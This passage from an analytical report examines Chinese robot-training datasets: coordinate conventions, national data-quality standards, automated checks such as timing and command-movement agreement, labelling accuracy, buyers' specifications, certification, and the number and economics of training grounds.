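which is about 14 millimetres. The edge of a folded towel may be thinner than that. The error also combines with those from the other links and from timing. With the 2-centimetre timing error from the earlier example, the total could reach 3.4 centimetres if both point the same way. Someone who knocks a camera during a shift can therefore spoil all later episodes without any visible fault in the files, which is why the Shanghai guideline recommends regular recalibration.

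Perfect calibration does not help if two datasets measure different points. One may record the position of the wrist and another the fingertips, perhaps 15 centimetres further along. Datasets can also measure positions relative to different parts of the robot. In the *SCAP* collection, about 70 percent of the hours gave hand positions relative to the robot's base or torso, and 23 percent relative to a camera in its head.

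The older of two AgiBot releases recorded the wrist relative to the head camera, while the 2026 release measured from the base of the arm and accounted for the length of the tool. Both used quaternions in the same format, so a user could not tell from the layout of the numbers that the measurements differed. The Shanghai guideline defines coordinate systems but does not specify which point on the hand to record.

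Researchers disagree about the best common reference for positions. *Open-HumanWAM* describes hands relative to the camera at each moment, which suits recordings from head-mounted cameras because the model's visual input comes from the same viewpoint. *PDRVLA* keeps positions relative to the arm's base or the room, whichever the source used, and records the choice in the metadata. A camera-based system makes human and robot recordings easier to combine, but the coordinates of a resting hand change whenever the camera moves. Converting between the systems requires the camera's calibration.

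If a recording doesn't include the camera's position relative to the robot, researchers can sometimes estimate it afterwards. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) did this from old videos for 16 datasets and about 97,000 episodes. A person had to step in when the software lost track of the gripper or misjudged its outline. The project covered only four types of robot, and the people who made the recordings could have written down the camera's position at the start.

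### One format or declared assumptions

A standards committee can prescribe a format, with metres, radians, one set of axes and 0 for a closed gripper. Alternatively, it can let producers keep their own conventions but require them to declare which ones they used.

A common format saves conversion work. If ten organisations each use their own format and want to exchange data directly, they need 90 converters, one for each direction between each pair. With a common format they need 20, two for each organisation. Users could also combine datasets without studying each one's documentation.

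But every producer would have to convert its data, and some conversions lose information, as the elbow example shows. A committee would also have to choose between base and camera coordinates while researchers are still comparing them. Even LeRobot, which many developers have adopted voluntarily, has changed enough between versions that recordings need to be converted.

Liu and colleagues ask producers to declare their assumptions and make them "inspectable", rather than imposing a method of synchronisation or a coordinate system. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends something similar for coordinate systems, calibration and the way the robot's controller interprets commands. The Shanghai association has also moved in this direction. Its 2024 text included a table prescribing the number and position of cameras, but its draft revision drops the table and accepts several file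 formats.

Declaration fails when producers leave the fields empty, as they did for the robot type in those 2,370 LeRobot datasets, or describe their choices in free text that software cannot interpret. For example, no program can convert "standard gripper settings" into millimetres.

Combining the two approaches seems more practical than using either alone. The committee could leave the storage format open but require a short list of declarations, with fixed terms for each answer. The seller of the towel episode could then deliver HDF5 or LeRobot files, whichever the buyer preferred, but would have to state the robot model, the point on the hand, the coordinate system, whether actions are absolute or relative, which gripper value means open, and which clock set the times. Software could automatically reject a file with a blank entry, but finding a wrong entry requires testing the data.

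## How data quality is defined, measured and certified

Testing a recording means checking whether the robot moved as the file indicates and whether it completed the task, such as folding a towel. China's two documents on this kind of quality are GB/Z 218.1-2026, the national guidance on real-world data, and YD/T 6771-2026, the industry standard on datasets. Public accounts of both are short and contain no numerical limits. More detail comes from research teams that have cleaned open datasets, from recording sites and from buyers' specifications.

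### What the two documents cover

GB/Z 218.1 sets requirements for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, and methods for evaluating them, according to Huawei Cloud, one of the lead drafters. The company calls the document a common yardstick for trading and sharing data and for evaluating models. 章 and 戚 say it is meant to guide the collection, processing, management and use of data. Neither account gives a threshold, such as the largest permitted timing error, or a formula for a quality score.

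The four terms come from general data management and could mean several things for a robot recording. One way to apply them to the towel episode would be:

| Term | Possible meaning in the towel episode |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The recorded elbow angle matches the real one, and the label "grasp" covers the moment of the grasp |
| Completeness | Each camera has all 1,200 pictures, and no joint readings are missing |
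| Consistency | The joint angles and the pictures show the arm in the same position |
| Timeliness | Each reading has the right time, or the dataset is recent enough to be useful |

The two meanings of timeliness lead to very different tests. A 40-millisecond delay between a picture and a joint reading can spoil a towel recording, but a year in storage hardly matters if the buyer uses the same robot.

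Even less is public about YD/T 6771. Its title covers both quality requirements and evaluation methods. CAICT, which led the drafting, describes it as the first industry standard on the quality of embodied AI datasets and says the AIIA, an industry alliance, published it in parallel and is promoting early trials. CAICT's August report on training grounds does not list the standard's indicators, pass marks or tests. Analysts cited by 中财网, giving their own view rather than summarising the standard, argue that model performance depends on how well the data match the robot body, how complete the force and touch readings are, and how precisely the sensors are synchronised.

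In its August report, published after MIIT had issued YD/T 6771 but before the standard took effect, CAICT wrote that the industry still lacked a uniform way to evaluate data quality. Each site had its own rules on whether to keep failed attempts, how to mark abnormal data and when to remove a poor trajectory. In November, MIIT approved five more standards for humanoid robots, including one on managing training data from collection and labelling to circulation and destruction, as 中财网 reported in *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026).

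A single set of thresholds would be hard to write because tasks differ so much. In Shanghai Securities News's *具身智能规模化落地 渴望“好数据”* (2026), Xiong Rong, the chief scientist of Zhejiang's humanoid robot innovation centre, says some precision factory work requires an accuracy of 0.05 millimetres. One Beijing buyer accepts a motion-capture error of up to 1 millimetre, which is small enough for folding towels but 20 times too large for that factory work.

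People in the industry also disagree about what "good data" means. Cai Zhenhui, whose company Huarui Zhipu (华睿智普) sells recording equipment, told the same newspaper that the movements should be clear, and that the data should suit different robots and models and preferably come from real workplaces. Song Bin, a vice-president of the robot maker Rokae (珞石机器人), thinks no single source is enough and wants a mixture of real and simulated recordings. The NDA's own definition of a high-quality dataset includes a measurable improvement in a model's performance. By that definition, a perfect recording of a towel may be worthless if the dataset already contains thousands like it. Accuracy and completeness can be checked in the file, but finding out whether a dataset improves a model requires training one.

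### Gaps, jumps and contradictions

The first checks require no understanding of the task. A forty-second recording at 30 frames a second should have 1,200 frames per camera, with timestamps about 33 milliseconds apart. If there are only 1,170, one second's worth of frames is missing. Software also has to find where the gaps are, because losing 30 scattered frames matters less than losing the full second in which the gripper closed on the towel.

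The team behind the robot model in *SWAM* (2026) looked for missing values, infinite values and the wrong number of action components in open datasets. It also checked whether the quaternions, which describe rotations, were valid. The squares of their four numbers must add up to 1:

x² + y² + z² + w² = 1

The set (0, 0, 0, 1) passes, but (0, 0, 0, 0), which a program might write when a sensor drops out, fails because it doesn't describe any possible direction of the hand.

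Some faults do not show up in any count of files and numbers. *CogACT2* (2026) pooled eight open datasets and had to correct wrong camera names. If a file labels the view of the whole table as the wrist camera's, every picture can be present and sharp, but a model receives the wrong view. *CogACT2* also used brightness statistics to find corrupted pictures, and repaired or removed incomplete and ambiguous instructions.

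Sudden jumps in the readings are another sign of trouble. Suppose an elbow sensor gives the following angles, in radians, at successive moments:

0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 1.53, 0.54, 0.55

A smooth curve through the other values would give 0.53 at the fourth moment, so that reading is off by one radian. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen team flagged a reading only if it was far from the smoothed curve and either the acceleration or its rate of change was also extreme. The second condition avoids flagging slow drifts, which can also depart from the smoothed curve but do not jump.

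The team also removed values far outside the normal range for each type of robot, but exempted grippers. A gripper spends most of its time fully open or fully closed. If it were closed in fewer than 1 percent of all pictures, a filter based on the normal range could treat every grasp as an error and delete the most important moments.

Two further checks compare different parts of the same recording. In one, software calculates the hand's position from the joint angles and compares it with the recorded position. The Qwen team mostly used this check to correct data. If the two positions differ by a constant amount, such as the distance between the wrist and the fingertips, a simple shift fixes the difference.

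In the other check, software draws the robot into the camera image at the position the joint angles imply. A second program outlines the real robot in the same image, and the team discards recordings in which the drawn and real robots overlap too little. The check can reveal a wrong camera position, a wrong joint angle or a timing error, but it does not identify which of them caused the low overlap.

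### Commands and the movements that follow

A recording can have plausible numbers throughout and still pair movements with the wrong commands. The Qwen team tested for this fault using the fact that a command should come before the movement it causes, or at the same time.

For each joint, the software smooths the commands and the measured positions to reduce noise. If the dataset records commands as changes, the software first adds them up to obtain positions. It then shifts one series against the other to find the delay at which they match best, a method called cross-correlation. Finally, it removes that delay and calculates how often the two series change in the same direction. In its simplest form, this "directional agreement" is

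agreement = moments with changes in the same direction / moments compared

Suppose an operator bends a robot's elbow and straightens it again:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command (degrees) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured angle (degrees) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The arm follows its commands two readings late, or about 67 milliseconds at 30 readings a second. Without a correction for the delay, only two of the first six changes agree, which gives a score of 0.33. After the software shifts the measurements by two readings, all six agree and the score is 1. Every real arm lags a little behind its commands, and a fair test should not penalise that lag.

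The team set a threshold for each dataset, typically 0.6 to 0.7, and excluded episodes in which the agreement for a joint was below it. The threshold is fairly lenient, since two unrelated series would agree about half the time by chance. Even so, 81 percent of the episodes from UR-type robot arms in RoboMIND, a widely used open dataset, failed the test.

The Qwen team links failures of this kind to unsynchronised clocks and lost data packets, but the percentage alone does not show which fault RoboMIND had. Some failures may be harmless. If a joint barely moves during an episode, its measured changes are mostly noise, so its score could be close to chance even in a sound recording. The result applies to only one type of arm, and the team still used about 1,400 hours from RoboMIND and its successor. A developer who takes the next measured position as the action, as some researchers do, might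 be able to use some of the rejected episodes too, provided the pictures are aligned with the measurements.

The result is still awkward for the standards effort because RoboMIND comes from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which co-led the drafting of GB/Z 218.1. Yicai reports that users have downloaded the dataset more than 20 million times. The recordings predate the guidance, so they can't show whether it works, but they do show that an experienced producer can publish data with a serious fault that many users may not notice. A quality standard could include the command test with little extra work, since the test needs only the numbers already in the file. The standard would have to specify the smoothing, the treatment of still joints and the threshold. Otherwise, two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same episode.

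### Dividing an episode into labelled steps

Annotators divide an episode into steps so that a model can connect each part of the movement with a description. In the towel episode, the steps might be reaching, grasping, moving, releasing and smoothing. CAICT found that some training grounds divide recordings into basic skills, while others attach free-form descriptions to time intervals. A third group uses true-or-false statements, such as "the gripper is holding the towel".

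Free descriptions give more detail, but software has more trouble comparing them. Annotators of Ego4D, one of the older video collections, described events in their own words, such as a person's right hand picking up a kitchen knife. A fixed vocabulary avoids having several phrases for one action but can lack terms for some actions. The Qwen team used 16 types of action in some of its training data, including "push", "press" and "flip". Smoothing a towel could be a push, a press or "other", so two careful annotators might choose differently. A shared list of terms therefore needs rules for such borderline cases.

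The volume of work makes consistency harder. A training ground can produce several hundred to several thousand hours of recordings a day, and some sites send the labelling to large crowds of workers. JD.com's data centre can have nearly 10,000 people labelling at once, according to CAICT.

AI models now do some of the checking. The Qwen team cut long episodes into short segments, then used a model that can interpret images to check whether each instruction matched the video. The model had to assess the objects, the action and the order of events before answering. If it found a mismatch or was unsure, several other models voted. This reduces the influence of one model's mistakes, though models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

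Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If each label is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that an episode with n steps contains no error is

P = pⁿ

At 99 percent labeling accuracy, about 18 percent of 20-step episodes contain at least one wrong label (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

| Accuracy per label | Error-free episodes, 5 steps | Error-free episodes, 20 steps | Error-free episodes, 50 steps |
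|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 98.5% | 93% | 74% | 47% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

Labeling errors are rarely independent. An annotator who misunderstands the task may mislabel a whole episode, which concentrates the errors in fewer episodes. Across 1,000 episodes with 20 labeled steps each, 99 percent accuracy allows 200 wrong labels. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 182 episodes, but they could all fall in as few as 10 or be spread across as many as 200.

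A buyer also has to specify whether the 99 percent refers to video frames or steps. If it refers to frames, a 1 percent error in a forty-second episode amounts to 0.4 seconds, which could result from the annotator marking the end of a grasp slightly late. If it refers to steps, an annotator could label a grasp as a release once in every hundred steps and still meet the requirement.

Some buyers ask for agreement between annotators instead of accuracy. If two people each label 97.5 percent of steps correctly and never make the same mistake, they agree on about 95 percent. But if both follow the same bad instructions, they can agree perfectly and still be wrong. To detect this, an evaluator needs some recordings whose labels experts have already verified.

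### Success, faces and acceptance

Whether an attempt is labelled a success or a failure depends on how success is defined. One site may accept a folded towel if its edges are within 3 centimetres of each other, while another requires 1 centimetre. The second site will report more failures even if its operators fold equally well. According to CAICT, companies judge success and failure by different rules, which is one reason their data is hard to combine. A usable rule for towels could specify the largest gap allowed between the edges, whether wrinkles matter, and whether the gripper must have let go.

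Sites also have to mask faces and other private details. They may need to hide a factory's equipment or processes too, since CAICT points out that some recordings reveal the core of a company's production. If software finds a person's face in 99 percent of 1,200 pictures, the person is still recognisable in about 12, and one can be enough to identify them. The percentage of pictures in which the software finds the face is therefore a poor measure of privacy, and an evaluator should check whether the person stays hidden throughout the recording.

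CAICT describes masking as part of the compliance checks that follow labelling. Masking the videos first would be safer when thousands of outside workers label them. However, masking can remove useful information. A robot learning to hand someone a towel may need to see where the person is looking, so a dataset for that purpose would need another form of protection, such as consent and restricted access.

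The site then decides what to accept. CAICT reports that reviewers at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center's site check whether the movement is complete, the labels are accurate and the scenes vary enough. They report problems to the people who record the data. Xia Hualin, who runs the site, told Yicai that cloud software processes the day's recordings overnight, staff inspect a small sample, and the customer can have the data the next day. In one project for a large client in the first half of 2026, more than 95 percent of the delivered data passed the client's validation. The site's own checks therefore seem to work well for that client, but another client with stricter tests could reject more of the same data.

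A standard that requires 99 percent accuracy has to specify how many labels to check and how to choose them. If 1 percent of labels are wrong, an inspector who checks 300 random labels has about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An inspector who checks only 50 has a 61 percent chance of finding none. If the supplier picks the sample, it could choose the best operators' work.

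Developers can also accept part of an episode. For recordings made with handheld grippers, *SWAM* marked which moments had valid positions and actions, and trained its model only on the valid actions. If tracking fails for two seconds of a 40-second episode, the developer can still use the other 38 seconds, which a rule that accepts or rejects whole episodes would waste.

*SWAM* also excluded robot data for reasons that have little to do with faults, including tasks that were too simple and robots with only one arm. A flawless recording of a one-armed task is useless to a developer who wants two-armed movements. If a standard combined faults and suitability in a single score, a buyer could not tell which of the two had lowered a dataset's score.

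### Whether to keep failed attempts

CAICT reports that training grounds differ in how they handle imperfect recordings. Some discard complete failures but keep episodes with clumsy or slightly incorrect movements, while others remove everything that departs from the prescribed procedure. More recently, sites have begun saving failures along with the moments before and after them, any human takeover and the recovery.

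The main reason to discard failures is that a model trained by imitation copies them too. Failures also take up storage and annotators' time. But the site still needs good labels, because it has to recognise each failure before discarding it. If a reviewer mistakes a failed fold for a successful one, the bad example enters the dataset whether the site keeps failures or discards them.

Supporters of keeping failures argue that a robot will make mistakes at work and must be able to recover from them. If the corner of the towel never slips in the training data, the model has no example of picking it up again. Xiong told Shanghai Securities News that high-quality data include all kinds of abnormal data as well as normal data. She added that abnormal events are hard to simulate fully and that simulated ones may differ from reality. If so, a site that deletes its records of real failures loses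 data it cannot easily generate later.

The two sides are partly talking about different recordings:

| What happened | Possible use |
|---|---|
| A corner slips, and the operator grasps it again and finishes the fold | Shows the model how to recover |
| The towel falls to the floor and the attempt ends | Shows which movements led to failure, but not how to recover |
| The fold succeeds after several hesitations | Shows a valid but slow method |
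| The camera freezes or the commands arrive late | Little or none for training, because the record itself is faulty |

The first kind is valuable even for a model that learns by imitation, especially if the developer can skip the slip and train on the recovery. The second is useful mainly for training methods that take the outcome into account. The value of the third depends on whether the buyer cares about speed. Almost nobody would want the fourth, but if a site labels all four kinds "failed", the buyer cannot separate them.

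Automatic filters can discard useful recordings of mistakes. The Qwen team discarded whole episodes of simulated data when a collision caused a sudden jump in the readings. That may be sensible for a simulator that calculates collisions badly, but when a real robot hits a table, the recording may help a model learn to recover. A site that wants to keep failures needs filters that distinguish a broken recording from an accurate recording of a mistake.

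A standard does not have to choose between the two policies. It could make them comparable by requiring every supplier to record:

- when an attempt begins and ends, and how many retries it may include
- the test for success
- the time and type of any failure
- whether a person or a model controlled the robot at each moment, and when recovery began
- how many attempts the site discarded, and for what reason

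The last item affects prices and pass rates. Suppose two sites each record 1,000 forty-second attempts, and 200 fail at each. The first site deletes the failures and sells 8.9 hours with a 100 percent success rate. The second keeps everything and sells 11.1 hours with an 80 percent success rate. Their operators performed equally well, but a buyer who sees only the totals might conclude that the first site is better or that the second is more productive.

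### What buyers in Beijing ask for

Buyers have begun to set their own requirements. The June 2026 list of wanted datasets published by Beijing's economy and information technology bureau has 65 entries, 16 of them under world models and embodied AI. The bureau publishes only summaries, so the full specifications may be stricter.

| Wanted dataset | Some of the requested content | Published quality requirements |
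|---|---|---|
| Human and robot recordings for industry, homes and shops | Body movements, surroundings, contact with objects | Clear, steady video; 99% label accuracy; masked faces |
| Perception data for several kinds of robot | Robot paths, object positions, speech, instructions | At least 98.5% label accuracy; transcripts that fully match the audio; three rounds of checks |
| Handling of soft textiles | Grasp points, fold lines, wrinkles, action phases, success or failure, abnormal samples | Synchronisation, validity, image and label quality |
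| Warehouse work | Package size and weight, grasp points, routes, success or failure, safety events | Continuous trajectories, synchronisation, varied scenes |
| Recordings from a UR7e robot arm | Colour and depth video, arm and hand positions, descriptions | Original recordings from the supplier's own arm during real projects |
| Real-world scenes | Video from several angles, movement paths | No scripted, laboratory-like or overacted samples; varied people and places |

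Only two of the 16 summaries give a figure for label accuracy. The lower figure is 98.5 percent, at which about a quarter of 20-step episodes would contain an error if errors were independent. Seven summaries mention timestamps or synchronisation, but none gives a limit in milliseconds. Buyers ask for success or failure labels in four summaries, and a buyer requesting gripper data also asks for labels that describe errors. At least some buyers therefore want information about failures, which suppliers cannot provide if they have deleted the failed attempts.

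The entry for soft textiles is closest to the towel example. It requires much more detail than a general label such as "fold the towel", including where the gripper should take hold and which edges should meet. It also requires readings from motion and muscle sensors on the worker's arm. Few existing video collections could meet that requirement, even if every picture and label in them were correct.

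Some requirements concern the origin of the data. The buyer of UR7e recordings rules out material scraped from the internet, and the buyer of real-world scenes rules out staged performances. Both conditions are hard to test from the files alone, so an evaluator would have to examine contracts, site records or device logs. *工业具身智能操作数据的采集、处理与可信共享* (韦, 费 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a data-sharing system for factories that stores evidence as the data change hands, so that users can trace what happened to a recording. This evidence would help an evaluator confirm where the data came from, provided that the first entry was accurate.

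The bureau's earlier list, from March, had more numerical limits. One buyer allowed no more than 2 percent of the data to be substandard, and another wanted annotators to agree on more than 95 percent of labels. A buyer of teleoperated recordings asked for consistent, fast movements and accurate grasps. This is in tension with the June request for natural scenes, in which people hesitate and do the same task in different ways. Both requests can be sensible, since one developer may want a robot to sort parcels quickly and another may want it to cope with a cluttered home. A single quality grade would have to favour one request over the other.

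### Certification of datasets

In 2025, the National Robot Testing and Evaluation Center issued the first certificate for humanoid robot datasets under the China Robot (CR) certification scheme. Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards*, a summary of an October 2025 People's Daily article, links the certificate to dataset standards announced at that year's Pujiang Innovation Forum. The standards cover data collection, labelling and storage. Pujiang X (DOME), a data platform also launched at the forum, handles data from collection to validation.

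The summary leaves out what the centre tests, how many recordings it examines and what score a dataset needs. The certificate cannot have confirmed compliance with YD/T 6771 or GB/Z 218.1, because neither was final in 2025. The centre may have used the standards from the forum, but Chinascope does not say so. For now, the certificate is evidence that a national testing body has examined a dataset against some set of rules, and a buyer should ask for the test report.

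Buyers would benefit from a more transparent scheme. CAICT notes that they often cannot check a dataset's quality before paying, and suggests that third parties could help buyers and sellers trust each other. An independent laboratory could inspect the full dataset under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Buyers could then use the laboratory's results instead of relying on the seller's own figures, without the seller having to give away valuable recordings as samples.

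A dataset is harder to certify than a robot in one respect, because its owner can change it at any time. If a company adds 10,000 new episodes from a less careful site, its old certificate no longer covers everything it sells. A certificate could instead apply only to a fixed version, which the laboratory would identify with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Alternatively, the laboratory could certify the site's procedures and return for regular inspections. CAICT is helping to draft a standard of this second kind, which would rate training grounds with up to five stars, based partly on the quality of their data. Buyers could infer from a good rating that a site usually works carefully, but they would still need to test the batch they bought.

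## Training grounds and the role of local governments

Local governments support many of the sites that such a rating would cover, providing land, money, buildings or orders for robots. In September, the NDA promised to guide local data authorities, and these training grounds were the most visible part of the work it would be guiding.

However, local bodies other than the data bureaus are often in charge of the training grounds. Guangxi's science and technology department guided the construction of one site. Qingdao's civil affairs bureau leads another, which trains robots for elderly care. In the port city of Fangchenggang, the city's investment company built one with the robot maker UBTech. The data bureaus may therefore have a say over the data but little over the buildings and robots.

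### Counting the sites

China had more than 70 training grounds in operation at the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction, according to CAICT. The sites are in 18 provincial-level regions, mostly around Shanghai, Beijing and the Pearl River Delta. Of the sites, 86 percent have replicas of industrial workplaces, but only about a quarter cover dangerous work such as mine inspection.

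CAICT calls these "incomplete statistics". Its researchers began work in April and interviewed and surveyed builders, operators, suppliers and customers. AgiBot, the robot maker Galbot and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center contributed to the report. They know the sites well but have an interest in presenting them favourably. The list of 18 regions omits Liaoning and Shanxi, although the report mentions sites there elsewhere.

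Other counts differ. The market researcher Interact Analysis found at least 90 sites in April, according to Yicai's *具身赛道“遮羞布”被揭开* (2026). In *遍地开花的数采中心，开始批量露馅* (2026), written for the business site Huxiu, 易 counted publicly announced centres with a fixed location and a certain number of robots.

| Count | Date | In operation | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | End of April 2026 | 64 | At least 26 |
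| CAICT | End of June 2026 | More than 70 | 46 |
| 易 | August 2026 | 84 | 22 |

The two counts have fairly close totals but differ by region. CAICT found eight open sites in Jiangsu, according to 新华网's *财经聚焦｜超70家启用，“机器人学校”正加速落地* (2026), while 易 lists 18 projects there. In Beijing, CAICT found eight open sites, while 易 lists only seven projects of any kind. To prevent duplication, a data bureau would first have to decide what counts as a training ground.

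Construction seems to have peaked. According to 易, companies and governments started about 2.7 projects a month in the year to March 2025 and 7.3 a month from then until January 2026. The busiest period was the first quarter of 2026, and new starts have since declined but not stopped. *多地推进具身智能公共验证训练平台建设* (吴 and 王, 2026) reports that a district of Hangzhou, the robot maker Unitree and three partners recently agreed to build a site that should open before the 2027 Spring Festival.

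### Who builds them and who pays

Companies such as AgiBot and JD.com have built sites mainly for their own models, and some universities run sites for teaching and research. But 易 found that joint projects between governments and companies are the most common kind. The government usually contributes the premises, funding and favourable policies, and the company brings robots and staff.

Cities like these projects because they are quick to set up. Someone who has worked on several of them told 易 that attracting a robot factory takes a long time, whereas a data centre needs only a building, robots and workers. The centres also create jobs. The head of a robotics company planning a site in Fujian told China Daily (2026) that each robot running around the clock needs about three technical staff. Smaller cities can offer cheaper rent and access to real factories, which CAICT considers one reason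 sites have spread beyond the big technology centres.

A site of several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to over a hundred million yuan. Robots are the largest expense, since a hundred humanoid robots at several hundred thousand yuan each cost tens of millions. Robot makers therefore profit from construction whether or not the data later sells. Leju won the tender for the second phase of the Shijingshan training centre in Beijing, a project worth about 83 million yuan. The district company behind it became Leju's largest customer in 2025, when its purchases of 33.4 million yuan made up 13 percent of Leju's revenue.

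An employee of a robot maker described a common arrangement to Yicai. The city and the manufacturer set up an operating company together, a local firm buys the robots, and the manufacturer agrees to buy the resulting data. The city can then report an investment, the manufacturer a sale and the training site income, even if no outside customer wants the data. *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (2026), a contributor's essay on 钛媒体, argues that such sites turn cash subsidies into purchase orders, as happened earlier with solar panels and electric cars. Such orders can help a young industry survive, but a manufacturer that promises to buy data before anyone has tested it gives the site little reason to improve quality.

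The first phase of the Shijingshan centre opened in March 2025 with about a hundred robots from the manufacturer Realman (睿尔曼), and the partners planned to trade more than a million data items a year. In late August 2026, news came out that the site had stopped operating and Realman had left with its robots. Zhongguancun Tongli, the company that leads the project, told Yicai that Realman's data had not met its requirements for quality and precision and had earned too little relative to the site's running costs. *具身智能迈向2.0* (喻, 2026) reports that Realman called its departure an upgrade, saying that the site was still essentially a laboratory and that robots needed data from real workplaces. Tongli's staff could not verify how much data Realman had sold.

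The site reopened in September with far fewer robots and more people in motion-capture suits. 华 (2026) reported in *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心完成2.0升级 “石景山区具身智能训练中心”揭牌* that it took a new name on the 21st. In between, a Shijingshan training centre took part in the NDA's meeting on robot data.

### From task order to accepted data

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center's site in Yizhuang, a development zone in the city's south-east, has about 150 robots in 40 configurations and roughly 100 devices for recording people. One of its tasks is wiping a kitchen stove. Combined with CAICT's general description of how sites work, the production line looks like this:

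1. **Order.** A customer, or the team that trains the centre's own Tiangong robots, specifies the task. Researchers usually ask for a number of hours and a variety of scenes, while a company that wants to deploy a robot asks for a result, such as a clean stove. The order also determines the robot and the recording method.
2. **Recording.** An operator steers the robot as it picks up a cloth and wipes the stove. This takes less than a minute. The operator then resets the props and does it again, many times.
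3. **Processing and checks.** Staff align, label and mask the recordings and reject faulty ones.
4. **Storage.** A single run can produce gigabytes, so a site with dozens of robots may add more than a terabyte a day.
5. **Training and testing.** The site trains a model on the data and runs it on a robot in the same kitchen. If the robot keeps missing the corners of the stove, the next order asks for more examples of corners.

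Many sites leave the last step, testing, to the buyer. CAICT considers this wasteful because a site may record thousands of hours of data before anyone discovers that a model learns little from it.

Acceptance rules have also become stricter. Fu Jinlong, who leads a team of ten operators at Shijingshan, told 中国新闻周刊 in *超70所“学校”，还教不会端盘子？* (2026) that a robot used to be allowed one or two more tries if it failed to grip an object. Now a single hesitation or tremor voids the whole recording. That rule produces smooth demonstrations but discards recordings of robots recovering from mistakes.

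Results can take months. Fu needed two or three minutes to fold a cardboard box by hand, but 14 hours to do it by controlling a robot. Seven months later, Fu saw a video of a robot folding the box without help.

### Hours collected and hours fit for training

CAICT warns that developers cannot train on all the data a site can collect. Fu estimates that a skilled operator gets usable data from a third to a half of an eight-to-ten-hour working day, similar to the three or four hours per shift in Yizhuang. 定焦One's *帮机器人“搞数据”* (2026) estimates that sites scrap 30 to 40 percent of robot recordings.

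The accepted recordings still need more processing before a particular developer can use them. 许 (2026) reports in *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量* that processing can cost three to five times as much as collection. About two-thirds of the centres in 易's survey use only one brand of robot, which limits who can use their recordings.

Sites also report their output in units that are hard to compare. 北京日报's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级改造* (2026) gives Shijingshan's output as almost 20 million data items a year, from nearly 270 robots. That is about 56,000 hours if each item lasts ten seconds, or 333,000 if each lasts a minute. A local government comparing two proposals cannot tell which site would produce more unless both use the same unit and count only accepted data.

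CAICT forecasts about 10 million hours of data for 2026. Xia Hualin, who runs the Yizhuang site, gave a much lower estimate, telling 中国新闻周刊 that real-robot data currently amount to a few hundred thousand hours and might reach a million by the end of the year. Part of the gap may exist because Xia counts only recordings made with robots, whereas many sites also record people. A public body that bases its planning on the higher figure could badly overestimate how much robot data is available.

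### Repeated tasks and incompatible definitions

More than 60 percent of the training grounds cover at least three industries, and 44 percent of those have the same combination of factory, home and shop. Almost 40 percent of the industrial scenes that sites have disclosed involve moving or sorting goods. CAICT attributes the similarity to sites choosing tasks that are easy to record, standardise and show to visitors. Few household scenes go beyond folding and tidying to tasks such as pulling a tangle of wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up.

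Two sites can both record towel folding without duplicating each other's data. If one uses small towels on a wooden table and the other uses large ones on a bed, a model can learn from the difference. But CAICT found little such variety. A site that records table tidying may use only a few tables, with the same objects in similar positions.

Sites also define the same task differently. One might start a recording with the towel flat on the table and end it when the edges meet. Another might start with a crumpled towel in a basket and end when the folded towel lies on a pile. If both label the task "fold the towel", a developer who combines the recordings would train the model on two meanings of the same instruction. According to CAICT, such differences prevent developers from simply joining datasets, even when the rooms look alike.

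Some buyers avoid the problem by using fewer suppliers. Yao Maoqing of 觅蜂科技 told 喻 that a model developer who mixes first-person recordings from several suppliers can hardly guarantee the result. Customers who used to try a little data from every supplier are now choosing one or two. Yao's company is one of the largest suppliers and would benefit from this trend, but the reasoning is plausible. If Yao is right, common definitions would help small sites most, because buyers could combine small sites' data with that of larger competitors.

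The robot makers who complained to Yicai in September about uneven quality also differed in how much they rely on such sites. Zhang Yufeng of Wujie Dongli said the company gets only a small amount of its robot data from them. Zhang wants to collect, train and test in real settings, since a team may discover safety problems only when a robot starts work in a café. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* adds that several companies have set up their own collection operations because of the limits of outside suppliers. The interviews show that buyers are familiar with the problem, but they don't establish how common it is, because they cover only a few companies and none of the robot makers gave a rejection rate.

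### The case for controlled settings

Site operators argue that a customer's factory is a poor place for a robot to learn from failure, because dropping a part there can stop the line, damage equipment or injure someone. In a copy of the factory, staff can make the robot repeat a mistake fifty times while changing the lighting, the position of the part or the wording of the instruction. They can then record more examples of whatever caused the failure and test the robot again.

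Xia told Yicai that nobody yet knows whether such large amounts of data will produce a good model, but that centralised collection increases the supply quickly and lets developers test the whole process from recording to deployment. Some customers evidently find the data useful. One demanding client inspected sites around the country, chose Yizhuang, and this year increased its order more than tenfold.

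These arguments are stronger for testing than for mass-producing data. To diagnose a robot's weakness, a site needs perhaps a few hundred hours of carefully varied failures rather than a hundred thousand hours of successful folds. Even people who run sites expect collection to move elsewhere. Hu Tongjie, who works for the company that operates a training centre in Beijing's Haidian district, told 牛 and colleagues that in the long term, valuable data should not depend on staged scenes.

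### Whether a site can pay for itself

CAICT gives a simple example of the economics. A site costs 50 million yuan to build and produces 100,000 hours of data a year. If it sells every hour and has no other business, it needs more than three years to recover the investment. CAICT does not give the price or the running costs behind this result, but the general formula is

payback in years = investment / (hours sold × price per hour − yearly running costs)

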